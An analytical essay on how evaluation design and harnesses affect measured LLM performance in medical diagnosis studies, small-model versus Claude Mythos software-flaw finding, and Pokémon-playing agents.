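| "i have sugar problem but skipped my shot cause not eating" | Insulin-treated diabetes, omitted insulin | Named the disease and the drug, and moved the disease to the front |
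| "breathing kinda weird and belly hurts im gonna sleep" | Deep, rapid breathing, abdominal pain | Described the breathing and dropped the plan to sleep |

Replacing "sugar problem" with "diabetes" is close to a re-encoding. Putting the diabetes first and leaving out the food poisoning adds information, because the writer has to suspect the illness to know which remarks matter. A programmer who shows a model only the faulty part of a program makes a similar selection. Describing the patient's breathing as "deep, rapid" includes work already done, because somebody had to observe it.

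This preparation can be a large part of a diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctor's opinion after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis.

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study from the University of Oxford, tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem themselves. In autumn 2024 the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten scenarios to act out. In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

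Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from five options ranging from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named were counted as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' list.

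Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

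| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the best course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

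The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a condition correctly. If 34.5% of the chatbot users did so, the control group's rate would be about 48%. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

### What was lost in each direction

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they read the scenario and in about 69% when they talked to a participant. The participants named one in only about a third of their own answers. The second drop was at least as large as the first.

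Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see how the first loss happened. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person acting out the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

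Two participants given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model recommended emergency care to one and lying down in a dark room to the other. Bean and colleagues use this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, which is reasonable because those three symptoms are worrying by themselves. But only one participant said the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, and it was in the first sentence of the scenario.

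The models gave people too little help in choosing between possibilities. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The conditions that participants listed were correct 39% of the time, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The models also made plain mistakes. In one conversation, a model gave a user in Britain an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

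It isn't obvious whether the model has a harder time with people acting out a scenario or with people who are ill. The participants could read their symptoms in written sentences, which real patients can't do. But a real patient can say exactly where it hurts when asked, while a participant may have no answer if the script leaves that out.

### Exam questions turned into conversations

A test can also require the model to gather the facts itself. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test, CRAFT-MD, built from 2,000 written cases, most taken from US medical licensing exam questions. A second language model reads the case and plays the patient, answering questions in everyday language. The model under test has to ask about symptoms, history and medicines until it is ready to give a diagnosis.

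These are the results for GPT-4, the best of the models they tested:

| What GPT-4 received | With four answer choices | Without choices |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Only the patient's opening description | 52.0% | 13.3% |

Most of the drop probably came from facts that GPT-4 never obtained. Rewriting the conversation as a single paragraph (third row) recovered about four of the 19 points lost with answer choices, and less than one of the 22 points lost without them. It should have recovered most of them if GPT-4 had collected all the facts but failed to put them together because they were scattered over many messages.

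The answer choices helped even more than the written case did, since removing them lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points on the same text. Some of that drop came from ambiguous questions, because dermatologists who checked the skin cases found that some had several possible diagnoses without the choices. But the dermatologists themselves scored 86% on written skin cases with choices and 87% without.

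*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery exam questions, and accuracy fell in conversation there too.

Even these conversations may be easier than real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, these named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people using the same chatbots. The scenarios that were hard for the simulated patients also differed from those that were hard for people.

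### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, went further and made the system order its own tests. They gave it only the first two or three sentences of each of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It could then question the patient, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, had the full case and revealed a finding only when the system asked for it specifically.

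In early trials, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention. That was a clue, because it showed that the doctors who solved the original case had not needed the test. Nori and colleagues changed the gatekeeper to invent plausible results instead.

"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" tested models with a short, simple prompt and also in a harness called MAI-DxO, which has one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for errors.

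| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in the harness | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in the harness, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 in the harness, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |

With o3, a single panel saved a lot of money but did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount, probably because o3 already did much of what the panel's instructions require. Across all the models, the harness raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, with the largest gains for weaker models.

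In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the simple prompt, o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The harness contains a method and no facts about any particular patient, so a hospital could use it on new cases. The gains also held up on 56 recent cases that the designers had set aside until they finished the harness.

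The doctors' 19.9% is much less informative. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalist doctors for cases that would normally go to specialists. They barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and other online sources, mainly because the published answers are online. The doctors therefore worked largely from memory, without the references and colleagues they would have at work. The models' scores also cover all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 recent ones, though the systems tended to do better on those 56.

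The benchmark still solves part of the problem for the system. The gatekeeper replies in clinical language, so the system doesn't have to interpret lay descriptions such as "breathing kinda weird". Every patient also has a disease interesting enough to be written up in a medical journal, so the system is never wrong to keep looking for such a disease.

### Newer models and real patients

Newer models perform well on cases in a patient's wording if all the facts are included. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that OpenAI's health chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from four written cases, each in 16 variants, with a prompt that required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbade it from asking questions.

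Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the study's 60 basic cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also had the cases rewritten in a patient's voice with the same facts, and a doctor checked the result. When the models answered by choosing a letter, they were right 81.8% of the time with the original prompt and 84.4% with the patient's wording. When they answered the patient in their own words, they were right 78.7% of the time. Everyday language therefore didn't hinder the models much, and the answer format mattered more.

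Missing facts still cause problems for current models. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on their case of the vomiting patient, using a simulated patient who revealed only what the model asked about. The diabetes came up in one of three conversations before the script disclosed the skipped insulin. When they added an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, the diabetes came up in none of three. By their summary, the instruction lists age, location, severity, timing and danger signs but not existing illnesses, which may have steered the models away from asking about them. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, every model recognised the danger.

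That result comes from a handful of conversations about one illness, and the same models did better on another. When the patient had a sore calf that could have been a blood clot, all six conversations revealed the long car journey that made a clot more likely.

Google's AMIE, a harness around its Gemini 2.5 models, is designed to lead the questioning. It takes a history, looks for gaps, and summarizes its understanding for the patient to correct before it suggests a diagnosis. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE before an urgent appointment. Among the 98 who then saw a doctor, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%.

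Real patients described their own illnesses, so the result is more relevant to practice than any simulation. But clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and a doctor watched every chat. The patients' own doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis that the researchers used to judge its accuracy. In the other 46 cases, its accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

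None of this shows that the gap in the Oxford study has narrowed. Brodeur and colleagues did not give AMIE a doctor's write-up of the same patients, so there are no unassisted and assisted scores to compare. They had no control group, and they measured what AMIE concluded rather than what patients would have concluded from its advice. The AMIE results suggest that a system built to ask questions can avoid much of the first loss. Measuring the second loss, between the model's suggestions and the person's decision, would require repeating the Oxford experiment with newer models.

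### Whose failure it is

The models had the medical knowledge, since they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full text. A defender of the models could therefore attribute the failure to the Oxford participants. An evaluator who concluded from the participants' answers that GPT-4o knew little about gallstones would be wrong.

But patients who fail to mention that a headache started suddenly usually don't know that it matters. The questioner's job is to ask, and doctors train for it. A model that knows what a sudden headache means but doesn't ask about it lacks a skill. The participants' own limitations can't explain the whole result either, because similar people in the control group named more conditions without a chatbot.

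The relevant score depends on who will write the case. A doctor who types up a patient's notes for a model selects the facts and puts them in medical terms as part of normal work, so a score on written cases is relevant to that doctor. That score is still likely to be too high, because whoever wrote the exam case knew the answer before choosing what to include, while the doctor may have guessed wrong and left out the fact that would have corrected the guess.

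## Software flaws shown to small models

In April 2026 the security company AISLE cut out the faulty code from two software flaws that Anthropic had just publicized and asked small, cheap models what was wrong with it. Anthropic had announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, including some that people had overlooked for decades. AISLE therefore knew the answer before it chose what to show the small models.

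Anthropic considered Mythos's hacking ability so dangerous that it gave the model only to selected organisations. That restriction would protect much less if models that anyone can download could do the same work. AISLE had a commercial reason to say that they could, because its business is an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws using models from several companies. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model".

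### Which parts of the work the models did

Finding a flaw takes several stages, and the two companies left different ones to their models. (A function is a named piece of code that does one job.)

| Stage | Anthropic's test of Mythos | AISLE's first test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Mythos ranked the files, and separate copies of it each examined one | AISLE picked out the faulty function |
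| Recognising a flaw | Mythos | The small models |
| Ruling out false alarms | Mythos ran the program to check its suspicions, and another copy reviewed the report | Not tested, because all the code was faulty |
| Proving that the flaw is real | Mythos wrote a working demonstration | Anthropic had already done it |

One of the two flaws was in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos spent several hours scanning hundreds of FreeBSD's files. The other was in OpenBSD, a similar system known for its security, which they had Mythos search about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. AISLE ran its test already knowing what the successful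 run had found.

Anthropic's staff also helped Mythos, with a harness that gave each copy its own file to examine and let it run the software, but an evaluator could do the same for any other program. AISLE gave its models the one function that mattered and told them which of its data came from the network. This help added information about the particular problem, much as BACON's programmers did by supplying only two columns.

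All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Fort says he did not test whether the models could find flaws across a whole codebase, and he calls the results an upper bound on how well they would do at that. He adds that a good harness would narrow the search to a function like this anyway. But such a harness would also pick out many functions without flaws, so the models would have to tell the difference.

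### The repaired function

Soon after AISLE published its results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a very fair test and ran six models three times on each version:

| Model | Found the flaw in the faulty version | Called the repaired version safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
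| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that a test flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that it passes. Across all six models, sensitivity was 100% (18 of 18) and specificity was 33% (6 of 18).

A program that always printed "flaw" would also have a sensitivity of 100%. Three of the models reported a flaw all six times, so no one could tell from their verdicts whether the function was safe.

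The models' explanations were better, since they described the actual mistake in the faulty version. For the repaired version, the most common argument was that a number might be negative and so get past the new check, but the code stores that number in a form that can't be negative. The models seem to have recognised a pattern that often causes problems without reliably checking whether anything prevented the problem in this case.

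Fort thinks his prompt somewhat encouraged the models to look for flaws, just as Apple's river puzzle implied that there was a way across.

Three runs on one function are also too few to show that GPT-OSS-120b is reliable, even though it got all three right. A model that is right 80% of the time would do the same about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). GPT-OSS-120b failed another of Fort's controls, harmless code that looks like a textbook flaw because it seems to put a user's input into a database query. GPT-OSS-20b passed that control, although it raised a false alarm on the repaired function every time.

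### Scanning thousands of functions

False alarms matter much more in a large scan, because nearly all the code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model flags all ten.

| Specificity | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 6,660 | 0.15% |
| 90% | 999 | 1% |
| 99% | 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 50% |

At 33%, somebody who spent 15 minutes on each alarm would need more than 40 working weeks to find the ten flaws.

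The real specificity of these models is probably well above 33%, because repaired functions look almost the same as faulty ones and are unusually hard to judge, and because much of a large program does nothing risky. But even a specificity of 99%, which would be excellent on most tests, would produce ten false alarms for every flaw.

### A harder flaw and a larger piece of code

The small models' answers varied much more on the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how several conditions interact. Fort graded them from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b's answer explained the whole problem, Kimi K2's explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B's described the code as robust. Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints, and his example names the kind of arithmetic behind this flaw.

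In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells code scanning, gave larger models less help. It ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each on the complete file containing each flaw. A model named the right function as its main finding in only three of the 80 runs. When Semgrep supplied just the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained much of the FreeBSD flaw every time. The OpenBSD flaw was still difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in all eight runs, and DeepSeek R1 once described all the conditions behind it but concluded that the code was safe.

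A different harness gave much better results with two of the same models. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first planned how to divide the file, and separate copies then examined the pieces. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD one.

Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so dividing the file into pieces probably helped a lot, although the prompts and scoring also differed. The model divided the file itself without knowing where the flaw was, so a programmer could use the same method on a new file. However, Vidoc, another security vendor, still chose the file. It also does not report how many false alarms there were, even though the FreeBSD file alone had 42 pieces.

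### AISLE's follow-up

AISLE then built a simple scanner that goes through every file in a program. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws with the briefing to hand, and then reviews its own findings several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence. Fort, in *System Over Model*, tried this on the complete FreeBSD file, which has 1,653 lines. Three models took part in both of his tests:

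| Model | Faulty: function only | Faulty: scanner | Repaired: function only | Repaired: scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Without the steering, two of the models missed the flaw at least once. GPT-OSS-20b stopped raising false alarms about the repaired function, probably because of the reviewing step. This is good evidence that a harness can make up for some of a model's poor judgement. But a run on the repaired file counted as correct if it reported nothing about this flaw, so the last column doesn't include false alarms elsewhere in the file.

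Fort also ran the scanner on all of the about 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. His team examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated most likely to be real and reported several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainer for the affected code confirmed one of them. AISLE's scans and tests for the follow-up cost under $100 in total.

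The new bugs are better evidence than the known FreeBSD flaw, which was not a held-out task. AISLE wrote the scanner after Anthropic had published that flaw, and tuned the scanner's prompts for the same broad family of mistakes. Fort doesn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again, and he says the scanner would probably miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full product has found.

The security trainer clearbluejar independently reran the scanner with Gemma 4 31B on about 50 FreeBSD files and reported the results in *System Over Model, Tested*. The scanner produced 157 candidates and accepted 30 as valid. Only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the known flaw. At that rate, 35,000 files would yield 21,000 accepted findings, although Fort's own scan, with another model, produced far fewer.

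Gemma had missed the known flaw because it hallucinated a safety check. It found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the same file, so a single run would have been misleading. The false alarms were harder to fix. An added step, in which the same model assessed whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, cut the 30 findings to five.

These experiments support Fort's view that the harness matters a great deal, and they show that cheap models can find some real flaws in a large program. They don't show that the small models can match Mythos, because people still had to sort through the results and no small model found the OpenBSD flaw unless the evaluator first gave it the function.

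### Mythos and the difference between finding and exploiting

Mythos's own false alarms are just as relevant. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that nobody could tell whether Anthropic's examples were representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave a partial answer in May 2026. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated as serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as serious ones.

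That is far better than one in 30, but the two figures come from different code and different harnesses. The 90.6% is also the share of alarms that are real, so it depends on how many flaws there are to find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, reports that Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. That doesn't mean its judgement was worse on curl, because a scan of code with hardly any flaws left will turn up mostly false alarms even if specificity stays the same.

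Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, it estimates that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's own results also show Mythos ahead. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos and Opus 4.6 known flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

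The advance in finding flaws is harder to measure. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. It concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Part of the reason is that Mythos is so good at writing exploits, since a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. AISLE's small models could only give reasons for thinking a flaw was real.

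AISLE's tests therefore didn't cover the ability in which Mythos was most clearly ahead. Fort asked the small models to reason about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw but never had them build and run an attack. He accepts that this stage may depend more on the strongest models.

Later comparisons have not separated the model from the harness either. AISLE reported six flaws in curl by late August, after systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly found none. This supports AISLE's claims for its full product, but not for small models specifically. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested one type of flaw in web applications, and Mythos came 15th out of 17 for the share of known flaws it found. But Mythos ran in a harness set up to look for many types of flaw, and Semgrep scored its answers differently from the others. A fair comparison would put Mythos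 and a small model in the same harness with the same budget, on code whose flaws neither the models nor the designers had seen, and count false alarms as well as flaws found.

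## Pokémon games with the screen translated into text

In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stalled partway through the almost identical *Pokémon Red*. The two models had different harnesses, as Mythos and the small models did, so the result couldn't show which was the better player.

Both games date from 1996. The player walks a character around a world of square tiles, trains creatures to fight, and wins badges by beating eight gym leaders. A model plays by choosing buttons and looking at the result, thousands of times. It has to read crude pixel art and remember where it has been.

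### Two harnesses in 2025

David Hershey of Anthropic built Claude's harness. He wanted to come as close as possible to giving a model a game with "no preparation, no guidance", according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, but he still had to add an overlay because AI systems struggle with pixel art. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built Gemini's harness and listed its parts on the page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025).

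| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot, with an overlay marking where the character can walk | Screenshot with a grid |
| Data from the game's memory | Some, as text | Position, team and map details, with labels on special tiles |
| Map | None beyond the screen | A text map of everywhere explored so far |
| Finding a route | A program that walks to any visible square | A second copy of Gemini that plans a route by reasoning |
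| Advice | A second Claude reviews the notes | A second Gemini comments every 25 turns |

Claude's harness gave more help in one respect, because its navigator was an ordinary program, while Gemini's route-finder had to reason out the route. But Gemini could plan across the whole explored map, while Claude had to realise for itself that the way round a wall might be off the screen. The labels mattered too. At one point the player has to cut down a small tree to continue. Gemini's harness read the tree from the game's memory and labelled it, whereas Claude had to recognise it in the picture.

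*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's finding that Gemini played roughly as well without an image of the screen. Finishing *Pokémon Blue* was therefore weak evidence that Gemini could read the screen.

Zhang also kept changing the harness during the run that finished the game. He says he made general improvements and gave only one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain guard twice to get a key. He asked viewers not to treat the runs as a benchmark.

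Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that changing the model inside Zhang's harness also had a strong effect on performance.

Zhang defended the map by arguing that people build a mental map as they play, which language models could not yet do by themselves. That is a reasonable argument for giving the model some help with memory, but a blank notepad would have helped only with that. The harness also spared the model from having to interpret the screen, because it took the map from the game's own data, while a person's mental map comes from looking at the screen and is often wrong.

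### One harness for every model

OpenAI's GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, but that count is hard to compare with those from other runs, because a step may be a single button press in one harness and a long sequence of presses in another. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) set out to make such results comparable in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. They chose a later game, *Pokémon Emerald*, divided the route to the first gym badge into 15 milestones, and ran five models in the same harness, which included a route-finding program, a tool for looking up knowledge, and separate agents for battles and puzzles.

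Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes.

This comparison removes one difference between the models, but a shared harness can still suit one of them better, as Sclar and colleagues found with prompt formats. Rankings can also depend on whether runs are measured in time or steps, because the game keeps running while a model thinks. In a competition on the same route, the winning team finished in 40 minutes with 1,608 steps, while the team that came fifth by time needed only 649 steps.

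Karten and colleagues also report that leading models without a harness completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. General programming harnesses, such as Claude Code, did not solve the problem because the models lost track of their progress.

### A harness that the model rewrites

Zhang then joined Karten's group for a follow-up. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, had the model improve its own harness while it played. It can edit four things:

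- its instructions
- its memory, a store of facts and plans
- its skills, which are reusable routines and programs
- its sub-agents, which are separate calls to the model with their own instructions, for example for battles

At regular intervals, a second call to the same model checks recent play for problems, such as walking in circles or a program that keeps failing, and then revises each of the four parts. The game continues from where it was, so the model can repair a tool in the same cave where the tool failed.

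The experiment compared three conditions on *Red* and *Emerald*, with at least three runs of each. The minimal harness supplied the screen, a text map, the buttons and a general prompt. The self-built harness started as the minimal harness and revised itself. The expert harness had human-written tools, including a route-finder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives.

The self-built harness closed "a majority" of the gap in button presses between the minimal and expert harnesses, though Karten and colleagues don't give a single percentage. Most of the remaining gap was in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in long battles. *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a related Princeton thesis, reports a better result for self-built harnesses. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they matched or beat the expert one until about 80% of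 the way through the thesis's benchmark.

The benefit depended heavily on the model. These are the median results for 24-hour runs on *Emerald*, as shares of 31 milestones up to the third gym:

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-built harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting from a harness built in an earlier run |
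| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13%, for about as much or more |

The self-built harness mainly saved money for Pro, which reached nearly every milestone without it. Flash's results varied a lot from run to run. Flash-Lite did worse when it had to maintain a harness than when it only played.

Even a stronger model can build a tool that holds it back. In one of Zhang's earlier runs, Gemini tried to fly to a power plant and wrote a tool to pick it from the menu. It called the tool in the wrong format, so the harness ignored the tool and pressed Down instead. Gemini recorded that the tool was working and repeated the call 842 times. The game doesn't allow players to fly to the power plant, but Gemini only worked this out after 1,003 turns, when it had scrolled through every destination.

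### The map in the minimal condition

The minimal harness still did an important part of the work. Its text map marks walls with #, open squares with a dot, people with N, and signs and other things to interact with as ?. With P for the player, a small room might look like this:

```
# # # # # # #
# . . ? . . #
# . N . . . #
# . . P . . #
# # # . # # #
```

Karten and colleagues describe the map as information that a human player could read off the screen. This is true except for a few squares beyond the screen's edge. In the terms used earlier, those squares are added information, and sorting the pixels into walls and floor is work done.

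The self-built tools probably depended on this map. Most of the improvement over the minimal harness came from the skills, especially the route-finding programs. Early in a run, these programs produced routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but the excess soon fell below 10%. A route-finding program needs data on which squares are walls, and the map supplies it. The result is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can write and repair such programs, but it doesn't show that the model could have made the grid from the picture.

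The map may also explain much of the gap between 98% here and effectively 0% for models without a harness, although the models and test conditions also differed. Every condition in the experiment included the map.

*Gym-V* (2026) did make that comparison, but on much smaller games. It trained models on four games and puzzles, including Minesweeper, using either the image alone or the image with a written description. The description helped in all four. In a longest-path puzzle, the model with only the image made little progress, while the one with the description quickly came close to the best possible score.

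### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its new general-release model, Claude Fable 5, had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, from raw screenshots. The harness had no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. Anthropic says earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with additional tools.

Anthropic didn't publish the harness, step count or cost, so a hobbyist, Qingze Hu, built a similar harness and described the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. All of Hu's results below come from single runs, which can vary a lot. At each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could act only by pressing buttons. After every 20 turns, it replaced the conversation with a summary. Winning the first badge took 1,785 turns and cost $65.40. Hu stopped at 2,000 turns, so the run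 supports Anthropic's claim about the early game but doesn't test the rest.

That was still a large advance. Hu compares it with *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), a test from the year before in which models played ten games from the 1990s directly. The best model completed 0.48% of them.

Even Hu's nearly empty harness had a prompt that listed what the notes should cover, such as location, objective and team. Hu later concluded in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* that this rule was still a design choice made for the model, and changed it.

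### Walkthroughs in the training data

Hu then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78 Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city, but the game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. The notes were also full of the official English place names, even though the screen was in Chinese because Hu used a fan translation.

The model had evidently learned the story from its training data, which probably includes many guides to the game. Inspecting the harness would not reveal this kind of help, just as it would not reveal Gemini 3's knowledge of the ARC colour code. Hu's prompt had told Fable 5 not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but the knowledge remains in the model, so such an instruction is not an ablation.

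Hu's other runs give a less tidy picture:

- In *Pokémon Sapphire*, Fable 5 again wrote down the route in advance and won its first badge at about turn 1,110. Hu, in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, credits the faster progress mainly to changes in the harness, which allowed freer notes and longer button sequences.
- In *Pokémon Crystal*, it never got past one early road in 763 turns, although it knew which town it was heading for.
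- Another model, Kimi K3, played *FireRed* and had no badge after 1,999 actions. It also predicted the parcel. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* attributes its slower progress to a poorer memory of the map.

Hu's explanation for K3 is plausible, but K3 may also be worse at reading the screen or planning. At one point it overwrote its note that it had delivered the parcel, which wasted a few hundred actions. The *Crystal* run also shows that knowing the next goal is not enough to reach it.

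### A game without a familiar guide

The most relevant rerun used *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game that Hu believes is almost absent from the training data. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu compares 2,000 turns of it with the same number in *FireRed*:

| | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Uses of "blocked" in the model's writing | 264 | 905 |
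| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Tokens written | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Fable 5 made roughly a third of the progress, by Hu's rough estimate of human playing time. It still learned the menus, caught a creature, and won a rematch after writing a plan for it. But it walked past a building where players heal their team, and couldn't find it when a task later required going there.

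The lack of a guide may not explain the whole difference. Hu points out that the new game starts in a warehouse maze, which is much harder than the village at the start of *FireRed*. Luck could also account for some of the difference, since each game was run only once.

Fable 5 drew a map in its notes using its own notation, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3's games. Zhang had argued that models lack the mental maps people build. This run gives his argument some support, because Fable 5 could see the building and write notes about the area, but its map was not good enough for it to find its way back.

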